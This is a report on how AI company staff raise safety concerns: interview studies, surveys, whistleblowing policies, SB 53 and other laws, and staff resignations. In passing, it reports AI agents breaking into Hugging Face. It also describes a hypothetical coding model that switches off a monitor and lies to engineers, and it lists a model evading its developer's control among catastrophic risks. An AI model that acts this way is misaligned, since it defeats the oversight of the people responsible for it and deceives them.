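A separate budget wouldn't help much, though, if a delay cost a reviewer a million dollars in shares. NASA's engineers didn't have that problem. An AI company could pay reviewers in cash, or let them sell their shares before they take the job.

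## Interviews and staff surveys inside technology companies

NASA gave its technical authorities their own budget and the power to withhold approval. Most people who worked on ethics inside technology companies around 2020 had neither, so they had to rely on persuasion. Several research teams interviewed them about how they did it.

### Four interview studies

Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019), in *Owning Ethics*, interviewed "ethics owners", who handled ethics across a company much as colleagues handled security. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed people in jobs from engineering to law whose work affected AI products. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, mainly interviewed responsible-AI staff and also spent about 40 hours at talks, conferences and webinars. Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's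 about power*, asked ordinary software engineers about any concern at work that the engineers themselves considered ethical.

| Study | Interviews | Who took part | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metcalf and colleagues | 17 | Mostly team leaders at companies with over 1,000 employees and a large presence in California | Not reported |
| Rakova and colleagues | 26 | Staff of 19 organisations, mostly in the US, found through earlier interviewees | Not reported |
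| Ali and colleagues | 25 | Mostly current and former responsible-AI staff | Under 17% of the 150 or more people contacted |
| Widder and colleagues | 21, plus 115 survey answers | Engineers who saw an open invitation, mostly online | Unknown, because anybody could answer |

These studies are now dated. Rakova and colleagues conducted their interviews in late 2019, and Widder and colleagues ran their survey in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT came out. The ethics staff worked mainly on problems such as biased algorithms, and none of the four teams set out to study companies that train frontier models.

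Colleagues were mostly friendly to ethics staff, but the friendliness didn't come with time, money or authority. Of the 26 people Rakova and colleagues interviewed, 11 did their responsible-AI work as volunteers on top of their official jobs, and 14 worked on it alone. When an interviewee raised an ethical problem, the usual response was to ask whose job it was. Ali and colleagues also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one of them had heard of an AI ethics team at their company.

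### Finding allies

Dave, a pseudonymous trust and safety worker in Ali and colleagues' study, prepared before presenting results to a product team. He found out whose opinion counted most there, then decided with the team's manager and an engineer whom to invite. One of Rakova and colleagues' interviewees took screenshots of an algorithm's bad results and sent them to important colleagues. An engineer in Widder and colleagues' study searched the staff directory for people with similar concerns and started discussion groups with them. Two of the three research teams compared such people to Meyerson's tempered radicals.

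Ethics staff told Ali and colleagues that they worked closely with interested teams and sometimes gave up on indifferent ones. This is a sensible use of limited time, but the teams that most need a review may then be the least likely to get one. These relationships also break down when a company reorganises. James, an intern, had three bosses in three months and couldn't find out which projects earlier staff had tried.

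### Presenting safety as product quality

Kate, who had worked on ethics at several companies, rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with engineers. She told them she was there to help them make a better product, which everybody could support. Metcalf and colleagues often heard the same argument in their interviews, and one interviewee added that ethics never makes a company money but can save it a lot. Some of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed pointed out that it is much cheaper to fix a problem before launch than after.

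An employee can win a decision on practical grounds without changing anybody's mind about the ethics. A machine-learning researcher told Widder and colleagues about a project to identify people in photographs, which he feared could lead to biased results and surveillance. He also told his managers that the team was too small for the project, and they switched to the easier task of checking whether two pictures show the same person. But a company that dropped a project for lack of staff might well return to it after hiring more.

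Companies also weigh product quality against other measures of success. James's team was supposed to show that leaving a harmful feature alone would lose the company more money than a change that made people use the product less. He never saw evidence that strong during his internship. Like Thiokol's engineers on the night before the Challenger launch, the team had to prove the danger, and the default was to carry on.

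A safety researcher at a frontier company can fairly call it a product fault if a model lies to customers about the work it has done. That label is harder to justify for a model that satisfies nearly every customer but could help a few people build a weapon, because most of the potential victims aren't customers.

### Getting into the launch review

Product teams often consulted ethics staff only after training a model, when a serious change would mean missing the launch date. Sam, who had since moved to a non-profit, said that nobody opposed her suggestions but that teams told her they had no time. Gabriel thought most of the annoyance would disappear if teams came to him earlier. According to Ali and colleagues, a few companies required an impact assessment at the start of a project and sent sensitive products to a committee. The interviewees who had seen this system mostly liked it.

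Siva, a director with no ethics role, argued for leaving reviews to product teams because each team had its own standards and a small fairness team couldn't keep auditing every product. The FAA delegates work to Boeing for a similar reason. But Siva also said that his company was well managed and that ethical problems rarely came up there, although academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

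Even a timely review can stall when there is no clear standard. When one ethics worker recommended tools for measuring fairness, engineers asked him whether they needed to reach 80 per cent or 85, and often there was no clear answer. Reviewing a product also doesn't guarantee influence over it. Ali and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which 80 per cent of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that organisations didn't carry out.

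Rakova and colleagues put these problems to 13 small groups at a machine-learning conference. Several groups wanted people at many levels of a company to have a veto over AI systems that nobody could overrule. The participants were enthusiasts designing an ideal company, so their proposals are not evidence that such a veto works. NASA's technical authority came closer to this than anything these interviewees described, but even there the administrator makes the final decision.

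### Saving objections for large issues

Ayesha, who had worked at several technology companies, described the etiquette of asking engineers for help: "You're supposed to ping them, but you can't ping them too much." She was talking about requests for engineers' time, so her remark is only indirect evidence that ethics staff save their objections for large issues. Doing so would make sense. The dissenters Hirschman described in the Johnson administration lost influence because everybody could predict what they would say.

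If a safety researcher saves her objections for one release in ten, her managers may take her silence about the other nine as approval. She could reduce this risk by recording smaller concerns in writing without asking for a delay.

A safety researcher may find it hard to tell whether she is still holding back objections for later or no longer has any. Metcalf and colleagues thought that because companies rewarded fast, measurable work, ethics owners became better at fitting in and less able to object. The ethics owners did not collectively aim to stop the industry, and some considered whether the market would allow a proposal before anyone else raised the question.

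### Using outside pressure

Nearly all the people Metcalf and colleagues interviewed said public criticism was a main reason their jobs existed. Journalists, academics and some employees had exposed problems such as Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data, and companies then hired people to prevent further scandals.

Rakova and colleagues report that some staff asked in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out about a problem. This gives a manager a reason to act and keeps the information inside the company. It works less well if the manager thinks nobody outside could find out, which may be true of tests on an unreleased model.

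Many ethics staff also wanted regulation, partly to get their executives' attention and partly because it might settle questions they were answering alone. Some worried that badly written rules would make matters worse. One engineer in Widder and colleagues' study considered going to the FBI. He expected the people who wanted a new system to start bending rules straight away, so he asked for all the requirements documents, intending to hand them over, but in the end he didn't.

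### When persuasion fails

Widder and colleagues found that the more a concern called the company's business into question, the harder it was to resolve. When an engineer noticed an error in simulations of construction cranes, the company investigated enthusiastically and fixed it, because nobody wanted a crane to collapse. Another engineer worried that software that rounded off the location of buildings would wrongly deny some people flood insurance. He suggested adding a "maybe" result for buildings near a boundary. The client told him she didn't care, his manager threatened to fire him, and he decided to quit. A third engineer, who worked for a payday lender, saw no point in raising his concern because it would have meant asking the founders to close the company.

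A safety researcher who finds that a filter misses some dangerous requests is in much the same position as the crane engineer. A colleague who thinks the company shouldn't train a more powerful model at all is closer to the payday lender's employee, even if both have the same job title.

Refusal sometimes worked. One engineer refused to make a rushed update to hospital software because he thought it would endanger patients, and told his manager to discipline or fire him. Management reconsidered whether it needed the update. Quitting or turning down work had mixed results. One client cancelled a project after a contractor left. Another company hired somebody else after an engineer turned down a contract, and the engineer thought it might have been more ethical to take the contract and do a bad job. A safety researcher who sabotaged work in this way could make a model more dangerous.

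Money and immigration status affected who could risk refusing. One engineer found it easier to leave because he had inherited life insurance money from his father. Another pointed out that Indians in the US on employer-sponsored visas may have to leave the country if they don't find another job quickly. Frontier AI researchers are usually much better paid, but a visa can still tie them to an employer.

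A friendly workplace could make it harder to object. Some engineers found it awkward to confront a boss they liked, and one said that working from home helped because he cared less about his manager's opinion. Others suffered badly from the conflict, including one who was so distressed by what his employer wanted that he vomited in the car park before work. Some of Rakova and colleagues' interviewees also described stress, and several had left their organisations within a year of the interviews, though the researchers don't say why.

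These accounts can't show how common such conflicts are, because Widder and colleagues sought out people with concerns. In a larger survey in 2024, more than half of 421 developers said they had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, according to IT Brew's *what to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026). But a developer can regret a project years later without having felt torn at the time.

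### Product ethics and catastrophic risk

Most of this evidence comes from people who worked on products. Rakova and colleagues excluded anyone whose job was purely research. An ethics worker can often show colleagues a harm that has already happened, such as a face-recognition system that fails more often on dark skin, but a researcher who studies catastrophic risk may have only a test result and an argument about what a later model might do.

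Many safety researchers at frontier companies belong to teams that the companies need in order to train usable models, whereas the volunteers Rakova and colleagues interviewed struggled to get their work mentioned in performance reviews. Launch deadlines, reorganisations and missing standards probably affect both groups, but frontier safety researchers may have more authority than the product-ethics interviews suggest.

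Interviews with people who worry about catastrophic risk have mostly covered AI rather than employers. Of the 17 experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety*, seven found it at least somewhat plausible that an AI system with the wrong goals would take control from humans, and two explicitly disagreed. Four stressed the danger of careless development by AI companies. Someone with that last view could reasonably refuse to work for an AI company or join one to make it more careful, so the view reveals little about the person's loyalty.

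### What Anthropic's staff expect

The same caution applies to *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a much larger survey that compared the views of Anthropic's staff with those of US adults. Ninety-one per cent of staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 per cent of US adults. More than half of staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80 per cent of their own current work by then, compared with 5 per cent of US workers. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their work also expected higher unemployment.

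*How AI Is Reshaping Work* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports a survey of 1,334 Anthropic staff and 10,980 US adults. If Anthropic invited all its employees, roughly a quarter answered. The staff who responded came from across the company, so the results don't describe safety researchers in particular.

These answers are evidence of what staff believe about AI, but not of disloyalty or conflict. An employee who expects AI to put many people out of work may see that as a good reason to help a careful company stay ahead. To learn about conflict, researchers would have to ask different questions, such as whether employees had ever wanted to warn outsiders about something but kept quiet because of their employer.

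### Whether AI staff trust reporting channels

AIWI, a non-profit that supports whistleblowers in AI, interviewed current and former staff of frontier AI companies. It says in *Call on AI Companies: Publish Your Whistleblowing Policies* that many of them don't know, understand or trust their company's internal reporting system. One felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedure. Another expected that using it would bring subtle, indirect consequences rather than dismissal.

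This differs from Boeing, where nearly all the delegated staff who answered the 2016 survey knew how to report pressure, but many still worried about doing so. But AIWI published its findings as part of a campaign, and people who agree to talk to a whistleblowing organisation are probably more worried about reporting than their colleagues. The interviews are therefore good evidence that some staff distrust these channels, but not a reliable measure of how many do.

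When the campaign began in 2025, five of the six companies it targeted didn't publish their whistleblowing policies. Anthropic later moved to publish its policy, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* A nervous employee can read a public policy without anyone at work knowing that she is interested.

AIWI's later survey, which Coventry University's ethics board approved, asks staff at six companies which concerns they might raise, what stops them and how their company handles concerns. It takes five minutes, or 15 with the optional second part. Respondents don't have to name their employer, which protects them but makes it hard to check who they are. AIWI plans to detect impostors by asking trivial questions that only insiders could answer and looking for inconsistent responses. It also promises to collect no metadata, but says elsewhere on the same page that it monitors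 metadata on how people complete the survey, which might deter cautious employees.

AIWI has not announced a response rate, and it would have trouble calculating one without knowing how many staff saw the invitation. Even a few hundred answers might come mainly from the most worried employees or from those who feel safe.

### What confidentiality and self-selection hide

Many of the people Ali and colleagues approached refused to be interviewed because of non-disclosure agreements, legal advice or worries about privacy. They might have had worse experiences than the 25 who agreed, or their employers might have had stricter lawyers. Four of the 25 refused to be recorded, and Rakova and colleagues recorded only 11 of their 26 interviews, so some of the evidence in both studies comes from notes.

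Anonymity also removes details that readers need. If three interviewees at unnamed companies complain about constant reorganisation, readers can't tell whether they are describing three companies or one. They also can't ask a company for its account of a dispute. Researchers who recruit through earlier interviewees tend to hear a narrower range of views, since people often recommend friends who see things as they do.

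Surveys run by an employer have a different weakness, which is that the employer may be able to identify respondents. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, a questionnaire about how staff use AI, begins with questions about the respondent's name, team and joining date. This does little harm when the subject is how often someone uses a chatbot. But in a survey about trust in management, removing the name wouldn't be enough, because on a small safety team the joining date alone might identify a person. An outside body could keep the individual answers and give the company only totals for large groups. Ideally, it would invite all safety staff to take part so that it could report how many declined.

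Successful objections are probably the hardest to find. Metcalf and colleagues point out that companies rarely talk about products they decided not to launch. An ethics worker who stopped one may not be allowed to mention it. Interviews therefore tend to record the arguments that ethics staff lost and the small ones they won.

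## Contracts, company policies and laws on what AI staff may say

Most technology companies protect confidential information with non-disclosure agreements, like those that kept some ethics staff from giving interviews. Until May 2024, departing OpenAI employees also risked losing equity they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI's paperwork let it cancel even vested equity if a departing employee didn't sign a release within 60 days. The release contained a lifelong non-disparagement clause and forbade people to mention that it existed. The clause stopped a former researcher from calling her old managers careless even if she revealed nothing new, whereas a confidentiality agreement would only have stopped her from disclosing information such as test results.

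Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in spring 2024, refused to sign the company's non-disparagement terms and put nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk, according to Tech Policy Press. On 17 May the news site Vox reported on the agreements. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed by the clause that allowed it to. Within a week, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity and released them from the non-disparagement terms, except where the company had also promised not to disparage them. Kokotajlo kept his equity.

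Even if Altman was right that nobody ever lost equity, the clause may still have kept people from speaking out. Those who signed it had a strong reason to stay quiet and couldn't explain why, so outsiders couldn't tell whether a former employee who said nothing was content or silenced by the clause.

In July 2024 the dispute spread to what staff could tell the government. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers* reports that insiders had written to the SEC, saying that OpenAI's agreements could penalise employees who took concerns to federal regulators and required them to give up any whistleblower award. SEC rules forbid companies to use confidentiality agreements to stop people from contacting the agency. OpenAI said it had never tried to prevent such reports, according to Transformer. Grassley (2024), a Republican senator, raised the same concern in a letter to Altman on 1 August, and the following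 May he introduced a bill to protect AI whistleblowers.

### "A Right to Warn"

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help them, because many of the risks they feared weren't illegal. They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

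1. A company should not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by taking away vested equity.
2. It should give staff a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. It should support open criticism and let staff discuss risks publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It should not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

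OpenAI answered that staff could already question the board at regular sessions, go to leaders' office hours or use an anonymous hotline, according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*.

The fourth principle is the hardest for a company to accept. The signatories agreed that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process if one exists, but they did not say who decides whether it has failed. If a researcher reports a dangerous model and the company releases it anyway, she will probably think the process failed, while her managers may think it worked because they heard her and disagreed.

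### Published company policies

In October 2024, OpenAI became the first frontier company to publish its reporting policy, according to AIWI. The Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) records that Anthropic still had no public policy in November 2025. Anthropic released one soon afterwards. Google DeepMind had not published one when AIWI reviewed OpenAI's revised policy in 2026.

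| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives a safety concern | Colleagues and managers first, or the Compliance team | An emergency alert system, a general forum, or the officer in charge of its safety policy | No published AI safety policy on this |
| Anonymous reports | Yes | Yes, for suspected breaches of its safety policy | Not published |
| Who can overrule managers | Senior leaders or the board, if Compliance passes the concern on | The board | Not published |
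| Public criticism | Leaks are misconduct, and the policy has no rule on opinions | A 2024 promise that non-disparagement clauses won't block safety concerns | Not published |

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) has separate procedures for misconduct and for AI safety concerns. The company aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days, sends it to investigators and normally gives an update within 30 days. For a safety concern, Compliance checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, without opening a formal investigation. It may then take the concern to senior leaders, an internal safety group or a board committee. OpenAI said in September 2024 that this committee could delay a release.

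If executives have read an evaluator's report and decided to release the model anyway, Compliance could therefore close her complaint without considering whether they were right. OpenAI's reason is that safety questions need a lot of context and people can disagree about them in good faith. That is a fair description of most safety disputes, and a compliance officer would be a poor judge of them. But an objector gets only another hearing from executives who may already have heard her, with no promise that anyone independent will decide.

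OpenAI promises not to retaliate, and it counts isolating someone as retaliation, as well as firing them. It also tells staff that they may go to an outside authority without telling the company first, but journalists and evaluators don't count as outside authorities. The policy lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct, along with mishandling restricted data and setting up unapproved communication channels.

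According to Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments*, the company has three internal reporting channels. Only one is specifically for anonymous reports, and it covers breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards a model needs as it becomes more capable. A researcher who thinks the policy itself is too weak has no breach to report. AIWI points out that the published reporting rules are explicitly not a complete whistleblowing policy, since Anthropic handles other misconduct under documents it had not released. AIWI also notes that outside research partners and evaluation organisations seem able to use the anonymous channel, which is unusual and useful.

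In July 2024 an Anthropic co-founder acknowledged that some of the company's severance agreements had contained non-disparagement terms, and said the company wouldn't enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns. Anthropic made a similar promise in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy also requires that reports about the officer in charge of it go to the board.

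Google's parent company, Alphabet, has a public code of conduct that forbids retaliation and gives staff a helpline, but it is a general code for a very large company. Google DeepMind may have good internal rules for safety concerns, but applicants can't read them before taking a job, and outsiders can't check whether the company follows them.

### California's SB 53

A company can rewrite its own policy, so a law offers firmer protection. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. In the version the Legislature passed, its special whistleblower rules apply only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They clearly cover someone who tests models for knowledge of biological weapons, but probably not a product engineer who comes across the same test results.

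Earlier drafts of California's AI law also covered contractors, who were later removed, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late bargaining narrowed who qualifies. Employees who don't qualify can still rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers any employee with reason to believe that the employer is breaking a law or regulation, according to the California Department of Industrial Relations.

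SB 53 protects two kinds of disclosure. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the Act's transparency rules, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model doing one of these things:

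- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

A model that gave thousands of people bad medical advice might injure far more than 50 of them without meeting this definition, because the injuries would not come from a single incident and bad advice isn't on the list.

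The employee also has to choose the right recipient. SB 53 protects disclosures to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The list omits the state's Office of Emergency Services, although companies must report incidents to it and members of the public may do so. An employee who wrote to that office might have to rely on the general whistleblower law, which requires her to suspect a violation. The attorney general is the safer choice. According to FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code*, the attorney general must keep a hotline caller's identity confidential during the initial review.

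Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must give monthly updates to the person who made a report and share reports every quarter with officers and directors, except those accused in the report. In its published policy, OpenAI promises only to tell a person who raises a safety concern when the review has ended. The company might cover the monthly updates in a separate notice, but covered employees are entitled to them either way.

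The law makes it easier for a covered employee to prove that a company retaliated against her. If the company fires her after she makes a report, she has to show that the report more likely than not contributed to her dismissal. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired her anyway. A court can order a temporary halt to the retaliation and, if she wins, make the company pay her legal fees. The Act's fines of up to $1 million apply to large developers that breach its transparency rules, not to retaliation alone.

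### The first year of SB 53

Nobody outside the government can yet tell how often AI staff have used these protections, because the reports are exempt from public-records requests and the attorney general's first anonymised summary is due by 1 January 2027. The whistleblower provisions do not seem to have changed in 2026, and FindLaw's July text has the original wording.

The public disputes have been about the rest of the Act. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the state said the incident did not meet the reporting threshold. SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or other serious harm. The exception is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, which counts only if the behaviour shows a materially greater catastrophic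 risk and occurs outside a test designed to produce it.

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had promised (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). At the end of September, the attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI as part of an investigation into the Hugging Face incident (California Department of Justice, 2026, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*). An insider with relevant evidence now has an official who is actively looking for it, which is a large practical improvement over a hotline.

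*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as trusting companies to manage their own risks while letting the government verify their claims, and says New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. Reports from employees are one of the few ways to verify those claims, so a narrow definition of who may report weakens the rest of the law too.

### The federal bill

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which Grassley introduced in the U.S. Congress with senators from both parties, would cover more people and more kinds of danger than SB 53. It would protect current and former employees and contractors at any company that develops or uses AI. They could report a violation of federal law, a weakness that might let someone steal an advanced model, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.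 The danger wouldn't have to threaten 50 people. They could report to regulators, law enforcement agencies, members of Congress or managers, and no contract could remove these rights.

The bill had still not become law in August 2026. In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Tech Policy Press considered the best chance of getting them to a vote.

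*The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis by Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), supports the bill but finds several gaps. The phrase "failure to respond appropriately" could require an employee to prove both that a danger exists and that the company handled it badly, and a company could cite almost any response in its defence. Staff at an outside evaluator aren't clearly covered, because they don't work for the AI company or, in many cases, for a paid contractor. The bill also omits violations of state law, so it wouldn't necessarily protect somebody who reported a breach of SB 53.

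Equity may matter most to a safety researcher. The bill offers reinstatement, double back pay and compensation for other losses. If a researcher earns $400,000 a year and wins her case a year after the company fired her, she would receive $800,000 in back pay. But if she also lost $5 million in unvested shares, she could still end up far worse off, because courts haven't settled how to treat unvested equity. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to mention equity explicitly.

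The federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act may protect employees of listed companies who report that their company misled shareholders, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*. Anthropic's staff may have gained this protection when the company listed its shares in November 2026. The Act might cover an employee who reports a false statement to investors about a safety test, but not one who reports a dangerous model that the company described accurately.

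### Europe

The European Union's whistleblower directive protects people who report suspected breaches of EU law that they learn about through work. OpenAI's appendix for EU staff lists former employees, job applicants, contractors and shareholders among those covered. People who are covered can report straight to a public authority. The directive protects public disclosure, such as going to the press or a civil society group, only if the authorities or the company failed to act in time, if there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or if an official report would probably lead to retaliation or the destruction of evidence.

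In November 2025 the European Commission opened an online channel for reporting suspected breaches of the EU's AI Act to its AI Office, which supervises the most capable models. Reports can be anonymous, and the directive's protection was due to cover them from 2 August 2026. Someone making a report still needs to suspect a breach, but this is less of an obstacle than in most of the United States. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so a company that ignores a danger may be breaking the law.

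Many Google DeepMind researchers work in London and are covered by British law. It protects workers who disclose information if they reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and that the information tends to show a danger to somebody's health or safety, even if nobody has broken a law. A contract can't override this protection, but the conditions are much stricter for disclosures to anyone other than the employer or an official regulator.

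### Three disclosures by the same researcher

Suppose Leila tests models at a large AI company in California. The company's logs show that a model used for internal coding repeatedly switched off a monitor and gave the engineers false explanations. Nobody had designed a test to produce this behaviour. Leila thinks it is a critical safety incident, which the company must report within 15 days. On day 20, her manager tells her that the lawyers disagree and that the team should drop the subject.

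| | She tells the attorney general | She sends the logs to a non-profit evaluator | She posts that AI has a 15 per cent chance of causing extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Protected, if she has reasonable cause | Not protected | Not protected |
| The federal bill, if it passed | Possibly protected | Not protected | Not protected |
| EU directive, if she worked there | Protected if she told an EU authority about a suspected breach | Protected only in the exceptional cases for public disclosure | Not a report of a breach |
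| OpenAI's policy, if she worked there | Permitted | Misconduct, unless the company had authorised it | No rule |

The first disclosure has the strongest protection. Leila is a covered employee, the attorney general is a permitted recipient, and failing to report a critical safety incident would violate the Act. She needs only reasonable cause, so the company couldn't lawfully punish her just because its lawyers' reading turned out to be correct. But the state's view of the Hugging Face incident would help the company argue that she lacked reasonable cause. She should talk to a lawyer before copying any logs. Federal trade-secret law lets her show secrets in confidence to a lawyer or a government official to report a suspected violation, but it doesn't cover every way of obtaining them.

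The evaluator might understand the logs better than anybody in the attorney general's office, but SB 53 protects disclosures only to particular recipients. Leila could send the logs if the company's agreement with the evaluator covered them. Otherwise, she would be relying on her employer's goodwill. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) treats OpenAI's dismissals of October 2026 as evidence that such reliance is dangerous.

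Her post about extinction reveals no confidential information, so it doesn't break an ordinary non-disclosure agreement. Whistleblower law doesn't protect her, because she isn't reporting anything to an authority. The American constitution protects free speech only against governments, and most American companies can dismiss staff without giving a reason. If she also called for a new law, California's rules against controlling employees' political activity might protect her. In practice, the post is probably the safest of the three for her career, since people such as Evan Hubinger have published frightening estimates and kept their jobs. It is riskier if she also calls her own employer reckless, particularly if she has signed a non-disparagement clause.

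### The case for confidentiality

AI companies have argued against whistleblower provisions in several laws, saying the provisions could expose trade secrets, according to The Information. Anthropic, however, supported one such law, SB 53. A trade secret can be worth billions of dollars to a rival, and an account of how a company trained or tested a model may reveal one even if the writer meant only to describe a danger.

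Sharing Leila's logs could do other kinds of damage. They might show an attacker how to switch off the same monitor, and the evaluator might store them less securely than the company does. If the model had worked with customers' files, the logs could contain medical records or private messages from people who never agreed to let a non-profit read them. She could remove names, but she might miss other details that identify people.

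Leaks can also make a safety team worse at its job. Researchers need to write down half-formed worries, circulate alarming results that may turn out to be errors, and admit mistakes. If they expect a colleague to publish these, they will write less. Managers will probably limit who can see the logs, and the next researcher in Leila's position may never find the problem. Much of this damage would be to safety research itself, so even a researcher who cares only about preventing disasters has reason to keep most of what she knows inside the company.

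These arguments are strong against publishing raw data but much weaker against a confidential report to a regulator. SB 53 keeps employees' reports out of public records and directs officials to consider trade secrets and security before passing a report on. Security can also be a reason to report, and the federal bill specifically protects people who reveal weaknesses that thieves could exploit. LawAI, which studies AI law, welcomed that provision.

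Confidentiality also doesn't justify a lifelong ban on criticism. Companies can protect their secrets with a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI kept its confidentiality rules when it released most former employees from their non-disparagement terms.

An AI company could reduce the conflict by naming one or two evaluators that any safety researcher may take concerns to, under an agreement that covers security and users' privacy. This would provide the independent organisation that the "Right to Warn" signatories asked for. Leila could then show her logs to someone able to interpret them, and the company would know in advance who might receive them.

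## Resignations and warnings by AI company staff

The AI company employees best known for their warnings became known by resigning and explaining why, posting on X, signing a joint statement, or sending their bosses emails that later reached the press, rather than by writing to a regulator.

### Four resignations

Jan Leike co-led the OpenAI team working on how to control AI systems smarter than people. In 2023 OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. Leike resigned in May 2024 and wrote on X that he had for some time disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities, that his team had struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do. In the same week, Vox revealed the exit terms that Kokotajlo had refused to sign. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks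 and still worked there in July 2026.

Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026. He wrote in a public letter that the world was in peril, and not only from AI. He said he had repeatedly seen, in himself and in the organisation, how hard it was to let values govern actions, but he made no specific accusations. He planned to study poetry. Newton (2026) recalls in *The AI safety vibe shift* that the resignation caused only a minor stir.

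Zoë Hitzig, an economist and researcher at OpenAI, resigned in the same week because the company had started testing advertising in ChatGPT. She argued in a newspaper essay that people had told the chatbot about their illnesses, relationships and beliefs, and that advertising based on those conversations could manipulate them. She did not object to advertising itself. OpenAI said that adverts would not influence ChatGPT's answers.

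Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 with a post that drew 159 million views, by Newton's count. He had never worked on a safety team. For three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, he researched pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing to build AI that improves itself. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports him saying that OpenAI's staff had not taken in how much was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but believed that no rival would be as careful.

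| | Job | Main complaint | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leike | Co-led a safety team at OpenAI | Safety got too little computing power and attention | Only with the company's records |
| Sharma | Led a safety team at Anthropic | People set their values aside under pressure | No, because he gave no examples |
| Hitzig | Economist and researcher at OpenAI | Advertising could exploit private conversations | Partly, since anyone can see the adverts |
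| Coxon | Pretraining researcher at both companies | Both companies are racing | Largely, since their leaders say much the same |

None of the four described a dangerous model or failed test that their employer was hiding. They may not have known of one, or confidentiality agreements may have stopped them from mentioning it. Outsiders therefore learned mainly that informed people were worried enough to leave. Leike's complaint was the most useful to a board or regulator, because either could have asked OpenAI how much computing power his team received.

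Resignations like these are easy to find because people announce them. Contented employees rarely announce that they are staying, and outsiders can't distinguish someone who leaves quietly over a safety dispute from someone who leaves for more money. We therefore can't infer from four cases in just over two years how common such disputes are. We also have only the leavers' own explanations. A person may resign because she is tired, has quarrelled with a manager and is worried about human extinction, but mention only the last reason in public.

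### What Coxon gave up

Coxon's reasons are easier to assess than most because he left before he owned any Anthropic shares. He told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he had worked there for four months and that shares begin to vest after six. If Anthropic spread his grant over the usual four years, another two months would have secured about an eighth of it. He pointed out that he no longer stood to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic. His case is hard to explain as an attempt to make the company's products seem powerful by exaggerating their dangers, which some people suspect AI companies of doing.

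Coxon still owns shares in OpenAI, but his warning seems more likely to have reduced their value than to have raised it. Frightening investors away from Anthropic shortly before its stock-market debut might have helped OpenAI, but he criticised both companies and thought OpenAI's staff understood the risks less well. The money he gave up is good evidence that he believes what he wrote, though not that he is right.

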